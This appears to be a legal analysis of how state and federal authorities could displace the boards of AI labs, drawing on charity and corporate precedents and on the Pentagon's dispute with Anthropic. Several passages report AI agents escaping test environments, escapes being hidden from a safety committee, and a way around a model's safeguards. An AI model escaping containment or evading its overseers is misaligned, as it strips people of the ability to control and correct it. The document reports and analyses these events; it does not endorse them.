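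The better Delaware route is the Court of Chancery's general power to appoint a receiver, which does not depend on section 226. The court can appoint one for a solvent corporation in cases of fraud, gross mismanagement, breach of trust or imminent danger of great loss that nothing else would prevent, but it treats this as a last resort.

California has an equivalent in section 17203 of the Business and Professions Code, part of the Unfair Competition Law. It lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to stop an unfair business practice, expressly including appointing a receiver, and it applies to companies from any state. To get a receiver, the attorney general would still have to explain why an injunction was not enough.

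Dissolving the Foundation would not close the operating company, so the lab could keep running. A dissolved charity's property has to go to another charitable use, so the Foundation's shares would pass to a different charity with a different board. It is doubtful whether the shares' special voting rights would survive the transfer. California's section 6511 also requires 30 days' warning when the charity could correct the problem itself, and lets the judge order a remedy short of dissolution.

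### Can California discipline a Delaware charity?

The OpenAI Foundation is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. Delaware's claim to govern its board rests on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its owners. Whether directors breached their duties, and whether a judge may remove them for it, are clearly internal affairs. Delaware's Supreme Court has held that the US Constitution generally requires other states to respect the doctrine.

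California's claim rests on where the charity operates. Section 12582.1 of the Government Code covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* adds that OpenAI built its charitable assets in California and has had little contact with Delaware.

The petition cites two court decisions, but neither settles the matter. *Holt* (1964) let a minority of trustees sue over the direction of a California medical college. In *Lidow* (2012), the former chief executive of a Delaware chipmaker claimed that the company had forced him out for reporting possible wrongdoing. The court applied California law because his claim affected public interests beyond the company's internal management. Bonta could argue that AI safety also affects such interests, but no one in *Lidow* asked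 a judge to replace a board.

OpenAI has mostly avoided this argument. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers denied that it had breached a "purported charitable trust". They argued that the charity's assets were mainly its stake in the business, that nobody had diverted them, and that the nonprofit had received fair value for its 2019 transfers to the for-profit company. They mentioned California's authority and the choice between the two states' laws only in a footnote, saying these points were not worth addressing while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. They did not concede either point, and OpenAI is now a defendant.

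Five months after that letter, OpenAI signed the memorandum with the California Attorney General. Its recitals list the nonprofit among the out-of-state charities he supervises, and in paragraph 6 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in California. The state's Evidence Code generally holds parties to the facts they recite in a written agreement, so OpenAI would struggle to deny these facts. Paragraph 5, however, defines the directors' duties by Delaware law.

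California can therefore probably investigate the Foundation, stop it from misusing charitable assets and enforce the memorandum, all in its own courts. Its case for removing directors is much weaker. Sections 5223 and 6511 are in a part of the code for corporations formed in California, and a California judge cannot dissolve a Delaware corporation. A San Francisco court could apply Delaware law instead, but it would be limited to Delaware's narrow grounds for removal. If Bonta wanted to remove the board, he would be wise to have Delaware's attorney general file in Chancery as well. The two offices already worked in parallel on the 2025 restructuring.

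### What the memorandum adds

Paragraph 24 sends disputes about the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, so OpenAI could not begin by arguing that such a case belongs in Delaware. Under paragraph 27, the memorandum stays in force until both sides end it in writing.

Some clauses help the attorney general supervise without a lawsuit. Senior managers of the operating company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. The attorney general can also hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review transactions that require notice. Their role is narrower than a monitor's and would not cover the July 2026 breach, which was not such a transaction. No clause provides for a replacement board.

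Paragraph 22 could let Bonta challenge the restructuring itself. He agreed not to object to it on the condition, among others, that OpenAI had not left out any material facts, and under paragraph 28 he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI hid something important in 2025, he could argue that his promise no longer binds him. The 2026 breaches do not prove that OpenAI hid anything, since they came later. He would need documents showing, for example, that OpenAI already knew in October 2025 that its test environments could not contain its agents.

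Undoing the deal would be harder than reopening the argument over it. Where section 5142 applies, a court cannot cancel a contract if another party paid in good faith without notice of the charitable restriction. OpenAI may have weakened that defence for its early investors by saying in its 2025 letter that they were "clearly notified" that the mission took precedence over profit. Even so, I doubt a judge would unwind a company this large if a narrower order could solve the problem.

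 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, and he has not publicly done so.

### Could the board give up its shares to escape?

If the directors expected a court to appoint a receiver, they might surrender the Class N stock, as paragraph 2 of the memorandum allows, to try to leave the receiver with nothing to control.

The main safeguard is the 21 days' notice that paragraph 19 requires before the Foundation consents to a change of control. The same notice applies to a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights. The paragraph does not mention a surrender of the shares. A surrender would presumably count as a change of control, since the Foundation would no longer control the company, but the memorandum does not define the term. A lawyer could also argue that surrendering shares is not "consenting"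 to a change of control.

If the Foundation does give notice, 21 days should be enough for the attorney general to go to court. A California judge can hear a request for a temporary restraining order on about a day's notice, and must then normally hold a fuller hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. The attorney general may have longer than 21 days, because under paragraph 20 a notice that lacks required information does not count as filed.

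The danger is that the directors could surrender control without notice, and the surrender could take effect the same day. Bonta would then have to ask a court to reverse it. His chances would be good, because the operating company would be the other party to the transaction and its directors know the memorandum's terms. Giving away control of OpenAI for nothing would also be strong evidence against the directors who did it. Still, an attorney general preparing to seek a receiver should also seek an order freezing the shares at the same time.

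Delaware law also bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 363 — Nonprofit nonstock corporations*. The Foundation therefore could not merge with the company it controls.

### People v. OpenAI Foundation

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 names the Foundation as its first defendant, but Attorney General Bonta brought it under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not charity law, according to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The other named defendant is the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the state can add up to 100 more people or companies later.

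Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper monitoring. He claims that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these incidents itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

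The state wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a misleading statement as one violation for each customer who received it.

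The reported remedies do not include a change to either board. But Bonta has sued under a statute that mentions receivers, in section 17203, and he has brought the Foundation before a California court. He could ask for further remedies if OpenAI ignored an injunction. To justify displacing the Foundation's directors, though, he would have to prove what they knew and did. The opening of the complaint refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", which is convenient in a nuisance case but would not be enough in a case about individual directors.

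OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's attempt to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the restructuring shows how hard it is for anyone but the state to enforce a charity's purpose.

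Under section 5142, the charity, its directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general can sue over a breach of charitable trust. The attorney general can also authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. Musk applied to be a relator, and Attorney General Bonta's office turned him down in April 2025. Bonta had already asked to be dismissed from Musk's suit, citing the Eleventh Amendment, which limits suits against states in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

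Musk pursued the case in his own name, arguing that his early donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI disputed that and pointed out that he had made the donations indirectly. He lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the trust existed. As of early December, no appeals court was publicly known to have changed the result.

The state would have more time to sue than Musk did. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives California's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust. The state could therefore still sue in 2028 over a claim that arose when OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, though Bonta's agreement not to object to the later restructuring would complicate the case. Bonta can also use the testimony and documents that Musk's lawyers made public at trial.

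### An order that takes only the votes

Suppose that in 2027 a court finds that the Foundation's directors knew the company was hiding escapes from the SSC, and did nothing about it. Delaware's attorney general asks Chancery for a receiver. Chancery is a sensible choice because Delaware law treats the shares of a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever their owner happens to be. A narrow order might read as follows:

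1. The receiver exercises every vote attached to the Foundation's shares in OpenAI Group PBC, both Class N and ordinary.
2. The Foundation keeps title to the shares, along with its other property and its grant-making.
3. The Foundation's directors may not vote, sell or surrender the shares, and may not give the company any approval that depends on the Class N stock unless the receiver agrees.
4. OpenAI Group PBC must treat the receiver's signature as the Foundation's when he appoints or removes directors.
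5. The receiver may not approve a merger or a sale of the business without the court's permission. He reports every 30 days and leaves after 180 days unless the court extends his term.

The second clause matters because a receiver over a whole Delaware corporation automatically takes title to its property, under section 292 of the Delaware Code. A custodian appointed under section 226 has the same title, as LegalFix's *Section 226* shows. The memorandum describes the Foundation's control as lasting "so long as" it holds the Class N stock. If title passed to a receiver, the operating company could argue that the Foundation no longer held the stock and that its special rights had ended. Lenders and suppliers could argue that control had changed hands. An order that transferred only the votes would weaken these arguments.

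The third clause is needed because the Foundation's vetoes are separate from its votes. Without it, the old board could still approve amendments to the operating company's governance guidelines, or block ones that the receiver's new directors wanted. The votes on the ordinary shares matter too, because if the old board kept them, it could join unhappy investors in trying to remove up to three of the receiver's nine directors within a year.

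The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, so the order would leave it with the old board. That makes sense if the operating company had deceived the committee. If the committee had ignored warnings, the receiver would also need the power to choose its members. He would have no direct claim on the company's staff, because the company owes its support services to the Foundation, so he would have to get information through the directors he appointed.

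The legal ground is the weakest part of the case. Chancery can use its general power to protect a corporation from fraud, mismanagement and great loss, but the regulator is mainly worried about harm to everybody else. A profitable lab can endanger the public while its parent's shares rise. The attorney general's best answer is that this parent is a charity whose stated purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, so a board that tolerates a serious danger to the public is also failing the corporation. The argument is respectable, but no court is known to have accepted it for an AI lab. The form of the order would at least be familiar, because judges already appoint receivers over shares to collect debts.

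### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust under Delaware law. Section 3327 of Title 12 of Delaware's code lets the Court of Chancery remove a trustee for a breach of trust, for a lack of cooperation among trustees that seriously impairs the trust, or for unfitness or persistent failure to administer it properly. The request normally comes from the trust's creator, another trustee or a beneficiary, but this trust has no beneficiary and its creator is Anthropic.

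An attorney general who could not show that the trust is charitable would have to persuade the Court of Chancery to act without a suitable applicant. If the court agreed, it could appoint interim trustees, though the founders and employees might still be able to overrule them.

Anthropic's stock market listing has created another way to take its directors to court. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders who own at least 2 per cent of a listed public benefit corporation's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. A state pension fund could easily meet that threshold. But it would be suing as an investor, and the usual result would be an order for the existing directors to reconsider a decision.

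### What the new AI laws provide

The frontier AI statutes require developers to disclose and manage risks, and violations carry civil penalties. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test their models, and require them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot appoint or remove a director.

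None of these three laws gives the state power over board seats. California's Unfair Competition Law may offer an indirect route, because it treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition. An attorney general who proved repeated violations of SB 53 could try to base a claim under section 17203 on them, and ask for a receiver if penalties and injunctions had failed. OpenAI would answer that the legislature chose a fine for those violations and could have provided for a receiver if it had wanted one.

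## How have courts and regulators replaced the boards of running institutions?

American authorities have replaced all the trustees of a charity that ran schools, and almost the whole board of a university, while both stayed open. A Delaware judge has also put an outsider on the board of a profitable company. In these three cases, the new people were in place between eight and 15 months after the first filing. In two other cases, the state got only a freeze on the sale of a chocolate maker and governance reforms at the National Rifle Association (NRA). None of the five institutions made anything like an AI model, so the cases are better evidence of how courts behave than of how a lab would.

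### Bishop Estate

The Bernice Pauahi Bishop Estate, an $8 billion trust that supported the Kamehameha Schools, was Hawaii's richest charity and had large commercial holdings. Its five trustees each earned about $1 million a year and helped manage it directly. The state's attorney general, Margery Bronster, began investigating them in 1997. In September 1998 she asked the probate court, which supervises trusts, to remove all five. She alleged that they had mingled their own interests with the schools' and were obstructing her investigation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate* (1998).

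Judge Kevin Chang began by replacing the trustees on a single subject, an audit in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was questioning their pay. In February 1999 he found that all five trustees had a conflict of interest over the audit, so he put a panel of five outsiders in charge of handling it and left the trustees in charge of everything else, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported.

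The panel then learned that the IRS would not negotiate a settlement until all five trustees had gone. The IRS was threatening to cancel the estate's tax exemption, which the outsiders later estimated would have cost $750 million, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Preserving estate's tax-exempt status* (1999). On 7 May 1999, after a five-hour hearing, Chang removed four trustees, accepted the fifth's resignation and immediately made the panel members interim trustees.

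Chang did not have to decide whether Bronster's allegations were true, because the trustees had missed a deadline they had agreed with her and the court's examiner, and their refusal to leave endangered the tax exemption. Bronster's own request for interim removal succeeded only at the end of August, nearly a year after she first filed, and covered just two trustees, as the Honolulu Star-Bulletin reported.

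Bronster had wanted one full-time administrator to run the estate. Chang instead let the interim trustees decide how to run it, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006). The interim trustees were a retired admiral, a former police chief, a former headmaster, a lawyer and the treasurer of an electricity company. They met the staff six days after the removal, and the schools stayed open. An alumni leader told the newspaper that the staff were "perfectly capable of maintaining the status quo".

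The gradual start probably helped, because the five had spent ten weeks on the estate's most urgent problem before they took over the rest. The court also had a standing duty to approve the estate's annual accounts, and Bronster's petition was part of that proceeding. No judge has such a standing role at OpenAI.

By December 1999 the interim trustees had settled with the IRS for more than $9 million and accepted five years of close oversight, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status* (1999). None of the old trustees returned, and the court has helped choose their successors ever since, under a procedure that has hardly changed in 25 years, according to its *Order Approving Amended and Restated Procedure for Trustee Selection* (2025).

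The takeover did not produce a full public account of what had gone wrong. When the trustees' insurer offered $25 million to settle the remaining claims, Bronster, who had left office by then, worried that many details would stay hidden without a trial, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii*.

### Adelphi University

In April 1996, professors, students and former trustees of Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, petitioned New York's Board of Regents, which had chartered the university and could remove its trustees for misconduct or neglect of duty. Three Regents held 27 days of hearings and, in February 1997, recommended removing 18 of the 19 trustees. The full Board of Regents agreed, with one dissent.

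The complaint was largely about the president, Peter Diamandopoulos. The panel calculated that he cost the university $837,113 in 1995–96. The trustees had also given him an option to buy a Manhattan apartment for $905,000, about ten months after the university bought it for $1.15 million.

In *Committee to Save Adelphi v. Diamandopoulos*, a panel of the New York State Board of Regents found that the usual protection for a board's honest decisions did not apply because most of the trustees had never made an informed decision about Diamandopoulos's pay. Small groups of trustees set his pay, and the board's minutes for 1985 to 1992 never described it. When the full board finally voted on his contract in 1994, nobody gave the members a copy. A lab's directors could lose the same protection if their minutes contained no discussion of AI models escaping from test environments.

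Because Diamandopoulos knew of allegations that a purchasing official had been stealing from the university and kept them from the board's audit committee, the panel held only him responsible on that charge and cleared the board. It also spared Donald Kagan, who had joined the board in December 1995 and attended his first meeting in June 1996.

By the same reasoning, a court would have little ground to remove OpenAI Foundation directors whom the company had deceived about the events leading up to the July 2026 breach, and even less to remove Paul Christiano, who joined the board that September.

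Adelphi's trustees tried to stop the hearings in court and lost six rulings between July 1996 and January 1997. The Regents could act without a judge's permission, as few other regulators can. The Spectator's *Peterhouse on Long Island* said New York was the only state with such a body.

The new board had dismissed Diamandopoulos by early March, as Times Higher Education's *Adelphi chief packs his bags* (1997) reported. The board took another year to hire a permanent successor, at $250,000 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adelphi University Hires a New, Cheaper President*. The university stayed open throughout. The Spectator, which sided with the old president, blamed the campaign against him for "immense damage to student applications", but any such damage came before the takeover.

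### Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust is the closest of the five to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a charity that controls a business. In 2002 the trust, which funded a school for disadvantaged children, held 77 per cent of the votes in Hershey Foods, a listed company, but only 31 per cent of the common stock. On 25 July the trust announced that it had told the company's executives to seek bids for the trust's stake, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. The trustees wanted to spread the charity's investments.

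Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked the state court that supervises trusts for an injunction to block the sale of Hershey Foods. His office argued that a sale could harm the local community, and he warned of lost jobs and tax revenue, Levy reported in *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*. The trust's lawyers replied that Fisher had no authority to ask for the injunction. They added that a delay would frighten off bidders, according to the Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale*.

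Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction on 4 September, a day after the hearing. It barred the trustees from any agreement that "would or could commit" them to a sale, as quoted in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. An appeal court upheld the injunction two weeks later, and the trustees voted against selling, according to an article by Komoroski.

Fisher got his order within six weeks of the announcement because he asked the court only to keep things as they were. A completed sale would have been hard to reverse, but the trust could still sell later if it won the case. The same argument would support an order stopping the OpenAI Foundation from surrendering its Class N stock.

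The case also gives modest support to an attorney general who fears harm to the public rather than to the charity. Fisher's argument was largely about people outside the charity, and two courts let the injunction stand. However, both courts were ruling on a temporary order, and neither removed a trustee.

Morgan later lifted the injunction as unnecessary but required the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any new plan to sell, PLANSPONSOR reported. OpenAI similarly owes California 21 days' notice before a change of control.

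The Hershey trust's managers had signed a reform agreement with the attorney general to avoid a lawsuit. After the attempted sale, the trust reorganised its management, and the two sides modified the agreement because the managers thought reform was no longer necessary. Former pupils sued to undo the change, but the trial court dismissed their case, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. By 2016, Pennsylvania was negotiating another set of reforms with the trustees (Fortune, 2016). OpenAI's memorandum has a similar weakness, because California and the company can end it by mutual agreement.

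### TransPerfect

TransPerfect, a translation company, had more than 3,500 full-time employees. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were joint chief executives and the only two directors of the Delaware holding company that owned the operating business. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the rest. By 2014 the founders were blocking each other's decisions on hiring, pay and acquisitions, and in May Elting asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian and sell the company.

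The court refused to appoint a temporary custodian that December and held a six-day trial. In March 2015 it appointed a corporate lawyer, Robert Pincus, as custodian, with only the power to mediate. When mediation failed, the court made him a third director that August, with a vote on important questions that divided the founders. It also told him to sell the company as a going concern.

The judge considered keeping Pincus on as a permanent tie-breaker but decided against it. In *Shawe v. Elting*, the Delaware Supreme Court decision that upheld the sale, Seitz (2017) explained that keeping him on would have involved an outsider and the court in the company's internal affairs, perhaps for decades. A state that wanted a custodian to supervise a lab's training runs for years would face the same reluctance from the courts.

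Pincus was not a translation executive, so he hired a management consultancy for financial and operational help, and one of its employees became the company's corporate development officer. The business had stayed profitable during the feud, but its staff had suffered, and the chief operating officer had written of a "mass exodus" from accounting and finance. Pincus favoured Shawe's bid partly because it would keep virtually all the employees, according to *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc.* (Bouchard, 2018).

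Shawe fought the process almost throughout. He deleted about 19,000 files from his laptop the day before experts were due to copy it, and the court ordered him to pay Elting about $7.1 million for misconduct in the litigation. He and his mother sued Elting's lawyers, her financial adviser and her husband. A TransPerfect employee sued Pincus and the judge.

Shawe nevertheless won the auction, in which Pincus had approached about 97 firms. Elting received about $287 million after tax, and Shawe ended up with 99 per cent of the company, even though the state's highest court had called his conduct "reprehensible". A regulator that orders a sale should therefore expect the people it distrusts to bid, unless the order bars them. Elting had asked for such a bar, but the judge refused, calling it "unduly punitive".

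The dispute continued long after the sale. The Court of Chancery did not discharge Pincus until April 2021, and it awarded him $3.24 million for fees and expenses from May 2019 to December 2020 alone. Bouchard (2021) attributed most of that amount to legal attacks by the company and Shawe (*In re TransPerfect Global, Inc.*). Delaware's Supreme Court largely upheld the award in 2022.

TransPerfect, which is not a neutral source, puts the total cost of the custodianship at more than $50 million. Bloomberg Law's *TransPerfect Loses Appeals in Delaware After Taking Case Federal* reported that the company sued Pincus in federal court, claiming that a bogus auction had made Shawe overpay by $70 million.

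### The National Rifle Association

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the NRA in August 2020 and asked a court to dissolve it. She alleged that it had misused charitable funds and that its chief, Wayne LaPierre, had spent its money on personal travel. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen struck out the request for dissolution. He ruled that she had not met the "rigorous" standard for closing an organisation that spoke for millions of members, according to *NRA Prevails in Dissolution Case*, an account by the NRA's own lawyers, Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors.

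Cohen objected mainly that the alleged misconduct had harmed the NRA, its members and its donors more than the public, and that milder remedies could address it. That reasoning would protect a lab less, because the state would be alleging a danger to the public.

LaPierre resigned on the eve of the trial in January 2024, and the jury found him liable for $5.4 million. James then asked for an independent monitor and a lifetime ban on LaPierre. In July, Cohen refused to appoint a monitor but barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years (Offenhartz, 2024, *Judge bars former NRA CEO Wayne LaPierre from working for group*). The judge thought a monitor would be expensive and disruptive, and he worried about government intrusion into an advocacy group's speech.

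The judge told the two sides to negotiate reforms that would reduce the control LaPierre's allies had over the NRA, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judge lets NRA keep its independence but pushes for reforms*. The final judgment, in December 2024, changed the NRA's governance and required it to hire a court-approved compliance consultant, according to the ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*.

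James had therefore won before a jury and still could not get even a monitor. LaPierre, the man at the centre of the case, had already left, which probably made her task harder. A lab's board could try the same thing by replacing its chief executive shortly before trial. OpenAI's lawyers would surely make a free-speech argument too, but it would be weaker than the NRA's because OpenAI mainly sells a product.

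### The five cases compared

| Case | Legal ground | Speed | Share of the board replaced | Effect on operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop Estate | Breach of trust and a threat to the tax exemption | 8 months from petition to interim trustees | All 5 trustees | Schools stayed open; new trustees met staff within a week |
| Adelphi | Neglect of duty | 9 months from petition to removal | 18 of 19 trustees | University stayed open; new board dismissed the president |
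| Hershey Trust | Attorney general's supervision of charities | 6 weeks from sale announcement to injunction | None by court order | Company carried on under the same owner |
| TransPerfect | Deadlock between directors and between stockholders | 15 months from petition to a custodian with a vote; 45 to approval of the sale | Neither director at first; the custodian became a third | Business stayed profitable; the buyer kept almost all staff |
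| NRA | Misuse of charitable funds | 52 months from lawsuit to final judgment | None by court order | NRA carried on with new governance rules and a consultant |

### Would a lab be different?

Replacing the OpenAI Foundation's board should be less disruptive than removing all the trustees of Bishop Estate, who were also managers. The worst disruption at Adelphi and TransPerfect came during the fight for control, which suggests that a regulator should worry at least as much about the months before a takeover as about the first day.

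Those months would matter more at a lab. If California's November 2026 lawsuit had asked for a new board and moved as quickly as the Bishop case, interim directors would arrive in July 2027, a year after the breach. At TransPerfect's pace, they would arrive in February 2028, by which time the court might be ruling on systems that hardly anyone still used.

Hershey's six weeks look much better, but a freeze suits a lab less well than a chocolate maker. Keeping everything as it was protected Hershey's workers, but at OpenAI in early July 2026 it would have allowed the tests that led to the breach to continue. A judge would have to order some activity at the lab to stop, and would need to know enough about the lab's work to choose the right one.

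This need for technical judgement is the biggest difference. The Adelphi panel had to decide whether a president's salary was unreasonable, and witnesses for both sides agreed that the test was whether it was more than two standard deviations above the average at similar universities. There is no agreed test for how much escape risk a lab may accept. A judge would hear conflicting testimony from experts, many with ties to the industry.

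A state could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing grounds that don't depend on the science. Chang relied on a missed deadline and the risk to a tax exemption, and the Regents relied heavily on what was missing from the board's minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent evidence might be a broken term of the memorandum, or proof that directors received a warning and never discussed it.

A court might also copy Chang's first order by leaving the Foundation's board in office but putting an outside panel in charge of one subject, such as the investigation of past escapes. The court could justify this by pointing to the overlap between the two boards. The panel would learn how the company worked before a judge had to decide whether to give it more power.

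But the panel in Hawaii only had to negotiate a tax settlement before it took over, and the schools' staff already knew how to teach. OpenAI's panel might have to decide whether a model was safe to keep in service. A retired admiral and a former headmaster would have to rely on the company's own engineers to judge that.

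## Which federal powers reach a lab's board, and where do they stop?

The federal government can move against a lab much faster than a state court can. In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models. But nearly all federal powers concern what a company makes, sells or exports, and they leave its directors in place. The government has put people it chose on company boards when an enemy owned the shares, when a foreign buyer wanted a deal approved, and when a company needed rescuing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in any of these situations today.

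### Orders about products

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, lets the president make a company accept a government order that he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before its other work. Wilful refusal is a crime. But the directors still decide how to fill the order, and the president gains no say over who sits on the board. The power does not extend to employment contracts, so an order to OpenAI would not oblige any engineer to stay.

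On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, warned Anthropic that he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is doubtful that this would have worked, because Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product, or that the restrictions were part of its terms. Hegseth chose a different measure, so no court had to decide whether those arguments were right.

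The DPA also lets the government collect information. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this power to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review notes. Such reports would help a regulator decide whether a takeover was justified, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An older law, section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, goes further by letting the president seize a plant if its owner refuses to fill an order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. A government agency then operates the plant, and the owner receives compensation. This would bypass a lab's board, leaving the directors in office but with no lab to run. However, the section covers facilities that produce "articles or materials", which fits a munitions factory better than a company that rents much of its computing.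 Few AI models are meant exclusively for the armed forces, either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply even Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security users, to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then freeze assets in which a foreigner has an interest. If a foreign fund's shares in a lab were frozen, the fund might be unable to sell or vote them. The president could not vote the shares himself, because the act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in them.

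Wartime law has allowed much more. In 1942 the US Treasury used the Trading with the Enemy Act to seize nearly all the shares of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical company linked to Germany's IG Farben. The company stayed in business under directors chosen by officials until the government sold it in 1965. This is the clearest example of the federal government taking control of a company through its shares while keeping it running, but it depended on a war and an enemy owner.

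The government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Amazon had told officials about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 that could expose the model's hacking abilities. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Anthropic's related Mythos model because big banks planned to use it. The government then imposed controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

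A ban on foreign access can amount to an order to withdraw the model from everyone, because a lab probably cannot separate its American users from the rest in 90 minutes. But Anthropic's directors kept their seats and could still decide what to train next.

Official policy that month was much less restrictive. Trump's executive order of 2 June rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. After the restrictions on Anthropic, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, suggested to Axios that regulators regularly assess each company's most capable models, including unreleased ones, perhaps every quarter. She argued that commercial pressure would rush any check tied to a release.

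### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also stop buying from a company. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

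On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. He relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The results of the two suits conflict, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

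| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), 2–1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The government acted over a contract term, not criticism |
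| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims on 27 August | The exclusion survived on 25 September |

Lin thought the government's reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The day after he signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also offered no evidence against Anthropic's account that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the model was on military systems.

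The appeals court's majority was more concerned with how Anthropic had trained Claude. Because the company could build its contractual restrictions into the model, the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

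On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

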